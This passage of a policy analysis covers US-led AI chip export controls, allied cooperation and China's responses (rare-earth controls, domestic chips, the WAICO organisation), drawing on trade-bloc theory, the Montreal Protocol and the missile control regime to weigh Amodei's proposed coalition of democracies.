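Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of these sales in the quarter to 25 October, which would have brought the US government about $600 million. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for only about 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the figure of 600,000 is too high. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason.

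The administration argued that selling the chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said in July 2025, when defending sales of a weaker chip, that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to it. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, and each order that goes to Nvidia leaves Huawei with less money for its next design. Nvidia argued that China would otherwise build its own alternatives. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

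Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose company competes with Chinese developers, told Bloomberg that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reports his argument that the United States was many years ahead in making chips and that the heads of Chinese AI companies blamed the embargo for holding them back. Amodei also rejected the comparison with telecoms equipment, arguing that spreading American technology abroad may have made sense there but that AI has far greater strategic consequences (Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*).

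China limited its imports to avoid becoming dependent, which counts against the administration's case. The limits also prevented most of the harm that critics feared. The Select Committee adds that China set targets in 2015 for making its own lithography machines, long before the broad controls, so it was unlikely to give up its own chip industry in exchange for access to the H200.

The decision hurt the coalition even though few chips arrived, because the allies withhold tools largely to keep China short of AI computing power, and the United States was now offering to supply some. The decision did not take sales from allied companies, since none of them makes a comparable AI chip, and TSMC earned money from manufacturing the H200. If the American offer cut the value of withholding the tools from 60 to 40 in the payoff table, both governments would be better off selling, at 42 and 44, and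 only American pressure would keep Japan from selling.

It is hard to establish what allied governments concluded. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan seems to have loosened its own controls in response, and the European complaints of 2026 were mostly about Washington dictating rules to European companies. Allies could plausibly have learned that Washington may trade away a control in its own talks with Beijing while they still bear the burden of their own. No ally could punish the United States for doing so.

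### What holds a coalition together

The reach of American law over foreign products is the best-supported explanation for the differences between allies' export controls. Japan and the Netherlands aligned their controls on advanced chipmaking tools after American diplomacy, and both are exempt from the widest version of the foreign direct product rule. But the Select Committee found that no ally has matched the American ban on supplying particular Chinese companies with any tools or services, and the exemption means that neither country has to. Allies seem to restrict sales only about as much as American pressure requires. Cost may also be part of the explanation, because companies now on the American lists provided 45 percent of four toolmakers' combined revenue from China between 2022 and 2024.

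Fear of losing supplies makes the legal threat credible. ASML can't build its machines without American parts or the lenses and mirrors it gets only from the German company Zeiss. ASML has told investors that without Zeiss it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". No member could easily leave and carry on alone. China can use the same fear, as the Nexperia dispute showed, so that fear holds a coalition together only where members depend more on each other than on the state they are trying to exclude.

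One case suggests that sharing intelligence can influence a partner's decision. According to press reports from January 2020, American officials gave the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report in July 2019 on what China could do with ASML's technology. The Dutch government then did not renew ASML's licence to ship its most advanced machine to China. But American officials had been lobbying hard for over a year, so nobody can say how much the report added.

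No member seems to have compensated another for lost sales to China, although Japan would need only 26 in the payoff table to be as well off refusing to sell as selling. The Select Committee proposes milder inducements, such as developing new tools together and exempting allied toolmakers from tariffs on Chinese equipment. For now, the AI boom is making up for the toolmakers' lost sales at no cost to any government, so it is hard to tell how much the allies would cooperate without it.

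Coercion has failed before when allies had strong enough interests of their own. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany had their companies deliver anyway, and the administration backed down after five months.

In other cases allies complied at first and then designed American parts out of their products. In 1999 the United States began regulating exports of commercial satellites as weapons exports, which in practice stopped China from launching any satellite with controlled American parts. A French manufacturer, now part of Thales Alenia Space, developed satellites without such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. Congress relaxed the law around 2013, after American manufacturers had complained for years of losing customers.

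Lithography machines are much harder to redesign than satellites, so the Netherlands would probably comply with the MATCH Act at first. But the law would give ASML and its suppliers a lasting reason to do without American technology, much as the June block on Anthropic's models gave France a reason to spend more on its own AI.

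## How excluded states respond

A state excluded from a club can find substitutes for what the club withholds, put pressure on the members, or form its own group. China has done all three. Many smaller states can also deal with both sides.

### Chips made in China

Substitution means replacing a withheld input with one's own product or another supplier's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. They presumably count chips designed by American companies as American, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Chhabra's figures implied about a quarter of a percent, and Epoch AI's upper limit for Huawei was 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The estimates vary widely, but China is well behind in all of them.

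Chinese factories can make more even as China's share falls. If American production doubled in 2026 and China's share fell from 2.5 to 1.5 percent, Chinese output would have grown by a fifth.

China's chip factories lack the best lithography machines and struggle to get enough high-bandwidth memory. These shortages are bigger obstacles than money. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, and in 2024 it added a package worth up to $47.5 billion.

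Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system and used about four times the electricity. Each Huawei chip therefore had about a third of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. In September 2025 Huawei announced a new generation of chips for each year from 2026 to 2028, memory of its own design, and systems of 8,192 chips in late 2026 and 15,488 a year later. China can spare the electricity, since it generates nearly two and a half times as much as the United States. But Huawei's design needs about five times as many chips, which is a drawback because China is short of them.

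Developers have also learned to train models with less computing power. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would have taken about 57 days. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to compensate. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with a ninth of its rival's chips can match the rival's current model in two years. By then the rival will have a better model, partly by using the same methods, because DeepSeek published many of them.

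Software is another difficulty, since most AI developers write their code for Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. It used Huawei's chips to run the finished model, which is easier.

Moonshot's plans suggest that Chinese chips still can't replace American ones for training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all the Nvidia chips it uses in overseas data centres. The sources are unnamed, and Moonshot may have reason to exaggerate the delay, either to persuade Washington that the rule is too harsh or to lower investors' expectations. Moonshot's release dates after 17 February 2027, when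 the grace period for existing data centres ends, will be better evidence.

### Whether the controls slowed China or sped it up

Critics of the controls argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they had lacked. The same reasoning was behind the H200 sales. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had an interest in selling to China, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years.

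Supporters of the American controls reply that Beijing had already decided to build its own industry. It was spending heavily from 2014, eight years before the broad controls. But the 2024 package came after them, so the timing gives each side a little support.

Huang and the supporters of controls are partly talking about different things, he about China's industry and they about the country's total computing power. Suppose that without controls China would get 100 units of AI computing power a year, 5 of them from Chinese factories, and that with controls it gets 30 from abroad, legally or not, and 15 from its own factories. Both sides would then be right, because the Chinese industry would be three times as big as it would have been without controls, while the country would have less than half the computing power.

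Whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers depends on how fast the industry would have grown without them. The controls took effect at different times, which provides some evidence. China could never legally buy extreme ultraviolet machines, lost access to many immersion machines from 2023, and can still buy various simpler tools. If the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers, their growth should have quickened after each cut-off, mainly in the tools that buyers had just lost. If Beijing's own policy was responsible, they should have gained about as much in tools that foreigners could still sell. However, governments chose to withhold the machines that are hardest to copy, so slow progress on those machines would be only weak evidence that the controls had no such effect.

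When the United States loosened its controls on H200 chips, Beijing kept most of them out, which suggests that it now wants its own chip industry whatever Washington allows. We can't tell from this whether Beijing would have been as determined without the 2022 controls.

On present evidence, the controls have probably deprived China of much more computing power than its factories have added in response to the extra demand. That could change if Huawei gets enough memory and SMIC enough machines, and the critics' argument is mostly about the 2030s.

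### Rare earths as counter-pressure

An excluded state can apply counter-pressure by making a club's policy expensive for its members. China's best means of doing this is its control over the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and many other parts. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

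In April 2025, two days after Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. They include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October, China announced controls on five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths.

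China's October rule on rare earths closely resembled American controls on foreign-made goods. A company outside China would have needed a licence from Beijing to export a covered product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. The usual American threshold is 25 percent. A $200 million machine could have needed a licence because it contained $200,000 worth of these metals. Beijing also planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or the machines that make them.

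The October rule never fully took effect. China suspended it for a year after Xi and Trump met at the end of that month. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the extension as part of a truce that both governments formally extended before another expected meeting between the two presidents. The suspension also covers industrial diamonds (*China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, Business Standard, 2026).

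In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip export controls, China announced a ban on selling it gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban is suspended until 27 January.

| Chinese control | Announced | Goods | Position in early December 2026 |
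|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to American military users | December 2024 | All dual-use goods | In force |
| Ban on sales to the United States | December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for exports to any country | April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
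| Wider licences, including for some foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment, and some battery, graphite and diamond materials | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the latest suspension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Global Rift describes the rare-earth extension as a reminder of who controls the supply. Both descriptions fit, because the extension keeps factories running but lasts only two months, so Washington has to keep negotiating.

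Counter-pressure from China has led the United States to ease some restrictions. In late May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and in early July it lifted the restrictions as part of a deal in which Beijing agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster. In November 2025 the United States also suspended the ownership rule that had set off the Nexperia dispute.

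But China's threat hasn't made Washington remove its main chip controls or stopped it from adding to them. The remote-access rule took effect ten days after China extended the rare-earth truce. Five days after the rule took effect, China still extended its suspension of the metals ban. It may have decided the rule wasn't worth a new trade war, or it may have wanted to save its threats for the coming summit.

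Using the threat also weakens it. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China withheld rare earths from Japan. Japan then financed an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. That was slow, and Japan still depended heavily on China. But the October 2025 rule would have applied to every country, including many that had no part in the chip controls, so it gave them all a reason to support new mines and refineries. Pax Silica is partly an attempt to build them.

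### How WAICO was founded

A counter-coalition gives states an alternative to the first club and disputes that club's right to make the rules. Guey and colleagues call this "competitive regime creation", a term they take from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. Dissatisfied states set up a new institution when they see little chance of changing the old ones from inside.

Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, announced the plan for the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He also presented a 13-point action plan whose principles included respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, safety and open cooperation. Little else happened in public for almost a year, and no country had formally announced its membership before the signing (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

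On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended, which gave the organisation some legitimacy. The next day he told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency, describes WAICO as established under the United Nations framework, but the agreement makes it an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

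Vajiram & Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, a guide for Indian exam candidates, lists the 29 founders:

- **Asia:** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
- **Europe and Latin America:** Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela

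Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later. India is the only one of the five original BRICS countries that stayed out.

No G7 country belongs to WAICO, and neither does any of the five states that Belfield places at the chokepoints of the chip supply chain. WAICO can therefore offer its members Chinese chips and models but can't replace what the American-led groups withhold.

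### What WAICO can decide and offer

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement creates only two bodies, a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to make a decision. It seeks consensus first and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

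If all 38 signatories ratify, the Council will need 26 members present to meet. With only 26 present, 18 votes will be enough for a decision, which is fewer than half of the full membership. China has no veto, and with every member present it would need 12 allies to block a decision. Formally, this gives small states more power than they have in the G7's groups, where they mostly take part by invitation. Magliveras thinks the voting article may cause problems in the early stages. Attendance is one possible problem, since a poor country may not send a delegation to Shanghai every year.

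WAICO's budget may matter more than its voting rules. Guey and colleagues wrote in June that nobody knew who would pay for the organisation, who would decide, or how it could make effective rules while admitting everyone. The agreement has since settled who decides, but CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, still found little information on funding or specific projects. If China pays most of the budget, as hosts of new organisations often do, the other members may hesitate to outvote it.

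In July Xi promised training and seminars for developing countries. Cao and Sun reported that after China ratified the agreement in November, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in the global South. This could be valuable to a government with few AI specialists. It isn't much of a reward for joining, however, because non-members can also download the best Chinese models.

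Open entry has a similar drawback. It lets WAICO grow quickly but leaves the organization with nothing to withhold from a member that ignores its decisions. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that the Council may admit observers, so a state could follow the work without signing anything.

CEIAS calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" but advises Europe not to dismiss it. That seems right, since WAICO's host, China, became the first state to ratify only a month ago. WAICO's first budget will be a better indication of its prospects than further signatures.

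### Beijing's reply to the San Francisco Declaration

China's public response to the San Francisco Declaration was mild. A commentary in Science and Technology Daily ten days after the signing argued that shutting China out would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of customers and places to test their products. It concluded that a few countries could not set limits on AI for everyone else, much as Guterres had said in Shanghai.

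This is a newspaper commentary, not a government statement, and its economic argument is only partly convincing while the AI boom makes up for toolmakers' lost sales in China. Beijing did not punish the signatories, and had little to punish, since the declaration is not binding. Beijing also extended the suspension of its metals ban the day before the commentary came out.

### States that deal with both sides

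Hedging means keeping ties with rival groups to avoid depending on any one of them. Kazakhstan seems to be the only state in both Pax Silica and WAICO, but the overlap is larger when looser ties and other groups are included.

| State | With the United States and its partners | With China | What it seems to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica | WAICO founder | Buyers for its minerals, and technology from both sides |
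| Kenya | Network of AI safety institutes | WAICO founder | Practice in testing models, and Chinese training |
| Brazil and Serbia | Global Partnership on AI | WAICO founders | A voice in two sets of discussions |
| Indonesia | Planned second phase of Pax Pass | WAICO founder | Faster cargo checks, and an early say in WAICO's rules |
| Malaysia | American chips in its data centres | WAICO founder | Investment from both sides |

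Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership. Xinhua reports that he thought WAICO could become a leading global AI institution. Discussing Indonesia, ANTARA argues that countries that take part from the start are better placed to get their interests into the rules.

These governments hedge in other fields as well. India's Ministry of External Affairs listed who attended the first meeting of the Board of Peace, which Trump created for Gaza, in February 2026. Six of the board's 26 members have since signed the WAICO agreement: Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

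States can easily hedge between the two groups at the moment because neither requires much of them. The US government also doesn't seem to punish hedging, since the November licence rule applied to Singapore as well as to three WAICO founders.

### A model of two superpowers

Kikuchi and Liu (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence*, work out what small states can gain when two great powers compete for them. They put all countries on a line from 0 to 1 that represents political outlook, such as views on human rights and the rule of law. The established power is at 0, the rising power at 1, and the small countries are in between. Each power may create a club and decides where on the line to put it. The established power goes first. Members share the cost equally, so a small country that joins gets

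g × (1 − distance to the club) − 1 ÷ (number of members, including the superpower)

where g measures how much it depends on that power. The superpower's own payoff has the same form, with g equal to 1.

The simplest example has three small countries, at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and g is 0.5. If the established power places the club at its own position, none of them join. Without a rival, it would choose 1/4, which is near its own position but close enough to attract all three. With a rival waiting, it has to move the club to 1/2.

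| | Club at 1/4 | Club at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established power | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Country at 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Country at 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Country at 3/4 | 0 | 0.125 |

The established power gives up half its payoff because the rival could form a club, even though it never does. The small countries together gain a third as a result, but the one closest to the established power loses.

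Small countries get this compromise only because they can act together. Suppose the established power stayed at 1/4 and the rival opened a club at 1/2. The country at 1/2 gets 0.125 if it stays in the established power's club. If it switched alone, it would split the cost with the rival and get nothing. If it switched with the country at 3/4, it would get 0.17, so both would leave, and the third country would then follow.

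How far the superpowers compromise depends on how much small countries need them. Kikuchi and Liu find that when there are many small countries that depend equally on both powers, no club forms if this dependence is low. If it is moderate, the established power has the only club and moves it towards the centre to keep the rival out. If it is high, the world splits into two clubs of equal size, and each power puts its club at home or one step away. Small countries therefore have the most influence while the second club is only a threat, and most of the compromise disappears once that club forms.

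The world seems to fit the third case in that both powers already lead AI groups, but in the model a small country can join only one club. Kikuchi and Liu explain that if countries could belong to both, the established power would lose its first-mover advantage, because it could no longer keep them out of the rival's club. Kazakhstan has joined both powers' groups, so the model is a better guide to what small states can win by bargaining together than to how they will divide between the clubs.

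The European Union's members bargained together with Pax Silica, with modest results. Through the Commission, they got the footnote on "superintelligence" into the San Francisco Declaration, which an ally acting alone might not have managed. The concession was very small, and the EU could turn to its own rules and companies as well as to China.

Hedging might also make a safety club easier to build. In the ten-state example, a rival's offer could break up the club only because members had to turn it down. If they could accept it and stay in the club, the club would need no larger reward than before the offer. A denial club can't allow this as freely, because a member with close ties to the rival may pass on what the club withholds.

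A supplier can stop a state from hedging by offering its best goods only to buyers that drop its rivals. The Emirati company G42 used to work closely with Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure it sold the shares and agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The Emirates have not signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan has not yet faced such a choice, because nobody has offered it nearly as much.

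## Whether exclusive clubs widen or divide

A small club can lead to a worldwide agreement or get in the way of one. Trade economists have argued about this since around 1990, when regional trade deals were spreading and talks under GATT, the worldwide trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, had stalled. In 1991 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether trade blocs are "building blocks of, rather than stumbling blocks to, GATT-wide free trade". *Big-Think Regionalism* (Baldwin, 2008) surveys the debate that followed. Bhagwati suspected that blocs would get in the way, while Lawrence Summers thought they were as likely to speed up worldwide liberalisation as to slow it down.

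### The domino effect

In the 1990s Richard Baldwin, who wrote that survey, had proposed an explanation for how a trade bloc could keep growing once it formed. When two countries drop the tariffs between them, exporters in a third country lose sales to competitors inside the bloc, so they press their own government to join. Each new member adds a market where outsiders are at a disadvantage, which increases the pressure on the remaining countries to join.

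Suppose a country outside a bloc loses 1 unit of trade for each member, and joining would bring a political loss at home equivalent to 1.5 units for country A, 2.5 for B, 3.5 for C and 6 for D. Each country joins if it would lose more by staying out. If the bloc starts with two founders, A would lose 2 units by staying out, so it joins. B would then lose 3 and joins, and C would lose 4 and joins. D would lose 5 by staying out but 6 by joining, so the bloc stops at five members unless D receives a payment worth more than 1 unit. But if a rival bloc offset 1 unit of each outsider's trade losses from the start, A would lose only 1 unit by staying out, less than the 1.5 it would lose by joining, and the bloc would never grow beyond its two founders.

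To widen, the bloc also has to let outsiders in. *Regional Trade Agreements* (Freund and Ornelas, 2009) reviews models in which trade blocs lead to free trade if any country may join, but can prevent it if members may refuse new applicants.

Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, tested the domino effect with an index of how strongly one agreement should push other countries to sign their own. They found this contagion across various methods and samples. But a country that feels shut out can sign a separate deal with another country, so contagion doesn't show that the agreements are merging into one.

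### Why a club may stop growing

Club members can lose interest in a wider deal. Freund and Ornelas give the example of a trade bloc in which one country's carmakers and another's steelmakers win new customers while remaining partly protected from the rest of the world. Both industries might have supported worldwide free trade before, but now it would expose them to new competitors. Companies also invest to suit their partners' markets, which leaves less to gain from opening up to everyone else.

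The same could happen in AI. If investors build mineral refineries because Pax Silica members want to avoid Chinese supplies, those refineries will need protection from cheaper Chinese competitors, and their owners will have a reason to oppose any deal that lets China in.

Outsiders can also obstruct wider cooperation. They may form their own bloc, as China did with WAICO, or they may already benefit from the existing one. In one of Ornelas's models, outsiders block worldwide free trade because the bloc has lowered its tariffs on them without asking for anything in return, while a general agreement would require them to lower their own. A government that can read the AI safety institutes' test methods without giving anything in return is in a similar position.

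### What trade agreements did to outsiders

Economists can partly test whether exclusive clubs widen or divide by checking whether countries that join a trade agreement then raise or lower their tariffs on non-members. Members have a selfish reason to lower them. Suppose a country buys shoes from an outsider for 100 and adds a tariff of 10. It then exempts a partner whose shoes cost 105. Shoppers save 5 by switching to the partner's shoes, but the government loses 10 in revenue. If the government cuts the tariff on the outsider to 4, the outsider's shoes cost 104, so shoppers switch back and the government recovers 4 in revenue.

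Many governments that gave trade partners preferential access seem to have cut tariffs for outsiders too. Estevadeordal and colleagues, cited by Freund and Ornelas, studied ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001. They found that a country that gave a partner free access in a sector with a 10 percent tariff tended to cut that tariff for outsiders by more than two percentage points. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues estimated a cut of about 3.5 points for Southeast Asia.

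Kuenzel and Sharma (2021), in *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs*, found a smaller effect in a worldwide sample. When the share of a product's imports that came from partners rose by 10 percentage points, the tariff on outsiders fell by about 0.4 points. The average share rose from 34.4 to 44.5 percent between 2000 and 2011. To separate cause from effect, they used what each country's partners sold to the rest of the world to predict that country's imports. The effect came mainly from deeper agreements, and they found none in customs unions, whose members set a common tariff on outsiders.

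In the worldwide trade round that ended in 1994, the United States and the European Union made smaller tariff cuts on goods for which they had already given some countries special access than on other goods, according to work by Nuno Limão and a co-author. Limão argues that they gave this access in exchange for help with other matters, such as drugs or labour standards. Cutting the tariff for everyone would make the special access worth less, so their partners would have less reason to help.

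This case resembles an AI club more than the Latin American one does. A club that supplies chips in return for safety rules or export controls makes the same kind of exchange. Its leader has a reason to withhold chips from outsiders even where it sees no danger in selling them, because chips reward membership only if outsiders can't easily get them. Members of a denial club also give up sales to outsiders deliberately, unlike a country that loses tariff revenue by accident.

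None of these studies settles whether blocs help or hinder worldwide agreements because, as Freund and Ornelas point out, nobody can observe how trade talks would have gone with fewer blocs. The United States, Canada and Mexico concluded a regional deal in 1993, and the worldwide round ended successfully a year later. Some economists think the regional deal put pressure on the Europeans. Baldwin concluded in 2008 that events had supported Summers's view, but the next worldwide round, which began in 2001, never produced a general agreement.

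### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a restricted group becoming universal. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics. It now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

Members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also banned imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and said they would consider banning products made with them, such as electronics. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) treats South Korea, which joined in 1992, as perhaps the most important case. South Korea's own production of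 the chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and a ban on products made with the chemicals would have threatened its main markets.

A year later the members decided that a ban on goods made with CFCs was impractical, because inspectors often couldn't detect whether a factory had used them. So the threat may have influenced South Korea even though members could not have carried it out. An import ban on products designed with uncertified AI would be just as hard to enforce, but it might also persuade some states before anyone tested it.

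Trade penalties did not bring in most poorer countries. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, although the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. India and China, with nearly 40 percent of the world's population, wanted money. Members set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years and added $80 million to cover those two countries. Once they had joined, staying out became costly for almost every other country. The OECD calls this the "accelerator factor", and it works like the domino effect. India and China were in the same position as D in the trade bloc example.

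The Montreal Protocol became stricter as it grew. Members first agreed to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1998. Within five years, the richer members had agreed to stop both by the end of 1995, except for a few essential uses. A country could accept the original treaty and refuse a later amendment, but members treated it as an outsider for the chemicals the amendment covered. By 1997, the treaty had 163 ratifications, the first set of amendments had 116 and the second had 72. The most willing states could so go further without waiting for the rest, and their trade bans pushed the others to follow.

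Two more of the Montreal Protocol's rules would suit an AI safety club. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* lets members trade with a non-member if they find that it fully complies with the treaty's controls, so a state can avoid the trade penalty without joining. Members also promised to discourage exports of technology for making ozone-depleting chemicals, but exempted equipment for recycling, destroying or replacing them. An AI club could similarly withhold chips from non-members but share testing tools.

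Luck also helped the treaty, because companies found substitutes faster and more cheaply than they had predicted, and some saved money by switching. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a powerful but dangerous model. The OECD says it is impossible to separate the effects of the penalties, the payments and the other reasons to join.

### Why the missile regime stayed selective

The G7 states announced the Missile Technology Control Regime five months before the Montreal Protocol. Its members almost never export rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and they restrict exports of the parts and technology for making them. The regime isn't a treaty, and each government issues its own export licences. A new state can join only if all members agree.

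The Missile Technology Control Regime has grown from seven members to 35, but the last to join was India in 2016. Applicants need strict export controls, and since 1993 the United States has expected most of them to give up missiles above the regime's range and payload limits, though it made exceptions for Ukraine and South Korea. Membership gives them no right to buy missile technology. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile and joined in 1993, and Russia joined in 1995. China applied in 2004 but has not been admitted, mainly because the United States doubted that Beijing would stop Chinese companies from selling missile technology.

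China nevertheless promised in the 1990s to follow the guidelines and published a similar control list in 2002, so a club can influence a state without admitting it as a member. North Korea made no such promise, and it sold missiles to Iran and Syria and helped Pakistan build its own. The missile control regime probably made missiles slower and more expensive to develop, but it couldn't stop states that had another supplier.

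Members also helped write a much weaker agreement for everybody else, the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, which asks states to report on their missile policies and announce launches in advance. More than 140 states have signed it, but China has not. The members thus kept their own rules strict by putting most of the world in a separate group with weaker ones.

| | Montreal Protocol | Missile Technology Control Regime |
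|---|---|---|
| Aim | Ending a harm that reaches every country | Keeping large missiles from states that lack them |
| Price of entry | Phasing out certain chemicals, with more time and money for poorer countries | Strict export controls, usually no large missiles, and every member's consent |
| Outside supply | Outsiders could make the chemicals but couldn't replace members' markets | North Korea and others sold missiles |
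| Main rivals of the United States | The Soviet Union and China both joined | Russia joined, but China did not |

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but the club's aim probably influenced the others. Ozone negotiators needed China, so they had a reason to pay it to join, whereas each new member of a missile club can see the club's plans and veto its decisions. A denial club can therefore stay selective without failing, but it is unlikely to turn into a worldwide agreement.

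### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 11 June 2026, Amodei proposed a club of democracies meant to grow by the domino effect. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking machines and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI among themselves, and defend each other against hostile uses of it. The coalition would start with countries that already share its values and gradually admit others willing to meet its standards. Amodei wants membership to become steadily more attractive and staying out less so. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he writes, but if it doesn't, the coalition would still leave democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments.

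Amodei's plan combines a safety club with a denial club, and the two aims conflict over China. Members would have to reject the use of AI for repression and adopt safeguards such as limits on mass surveillance. The Chinese government could hardly do that without changing how it rules. The conditions of entry are therefore hardest to meet for the state that a safety club most needs, as they were for D. The United States would not yet fully qualify either, since Amodei presents several of these safeguards as changes to American law.

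The plan could work for many other countries. The Emirati company G42 has already given up Chinese equipment and investments to get closer to American suppliers. But the reward would have to be reliable, and the day after Amodei published the essay, the American government cut every ally off from Anthropic's two strongest models.

### Dangers beyond the coalition

Ryan (2026) answered Amodei within two days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, a research body in Tokyo. He agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models but objects to the coalition. He argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people inside and outside the coalition, and that inspectors must see the places where risks arise, which may be in countries the coalition distrusts. He adds that states are more likely to follow rules they helped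 write. Ryan also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and cyber defences.

Ryan prefers the example of nuclear weapons, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections included rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on ways to verify what AI developers do. He also wants a body broader than any one coalition to have the authority to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

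A supporter of the coalition can accept that the dangers cross borders and still doubt that a UN process would deal with them in time. Ryan mentions that in 2001, after a decade of work, the United States walked away from talks on biological weapons inspections, which shows how a single powerful state can stop a broad agreement. A coalition could at least bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The nuclear example also partly supports small groups, because the United States and the Soviet Union together drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before other states signed it.

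But that small group included the main rival. A coalition without China would have to rely on withholding chips to limit the danger from Chinese models, the best of which are only months behind American ones. Ryan's objection is therefore strong against a coalition that tries to manage the risks alone, but weaker against one that agrees on rules for its own members while negotiating with China.

### The Chinese objection

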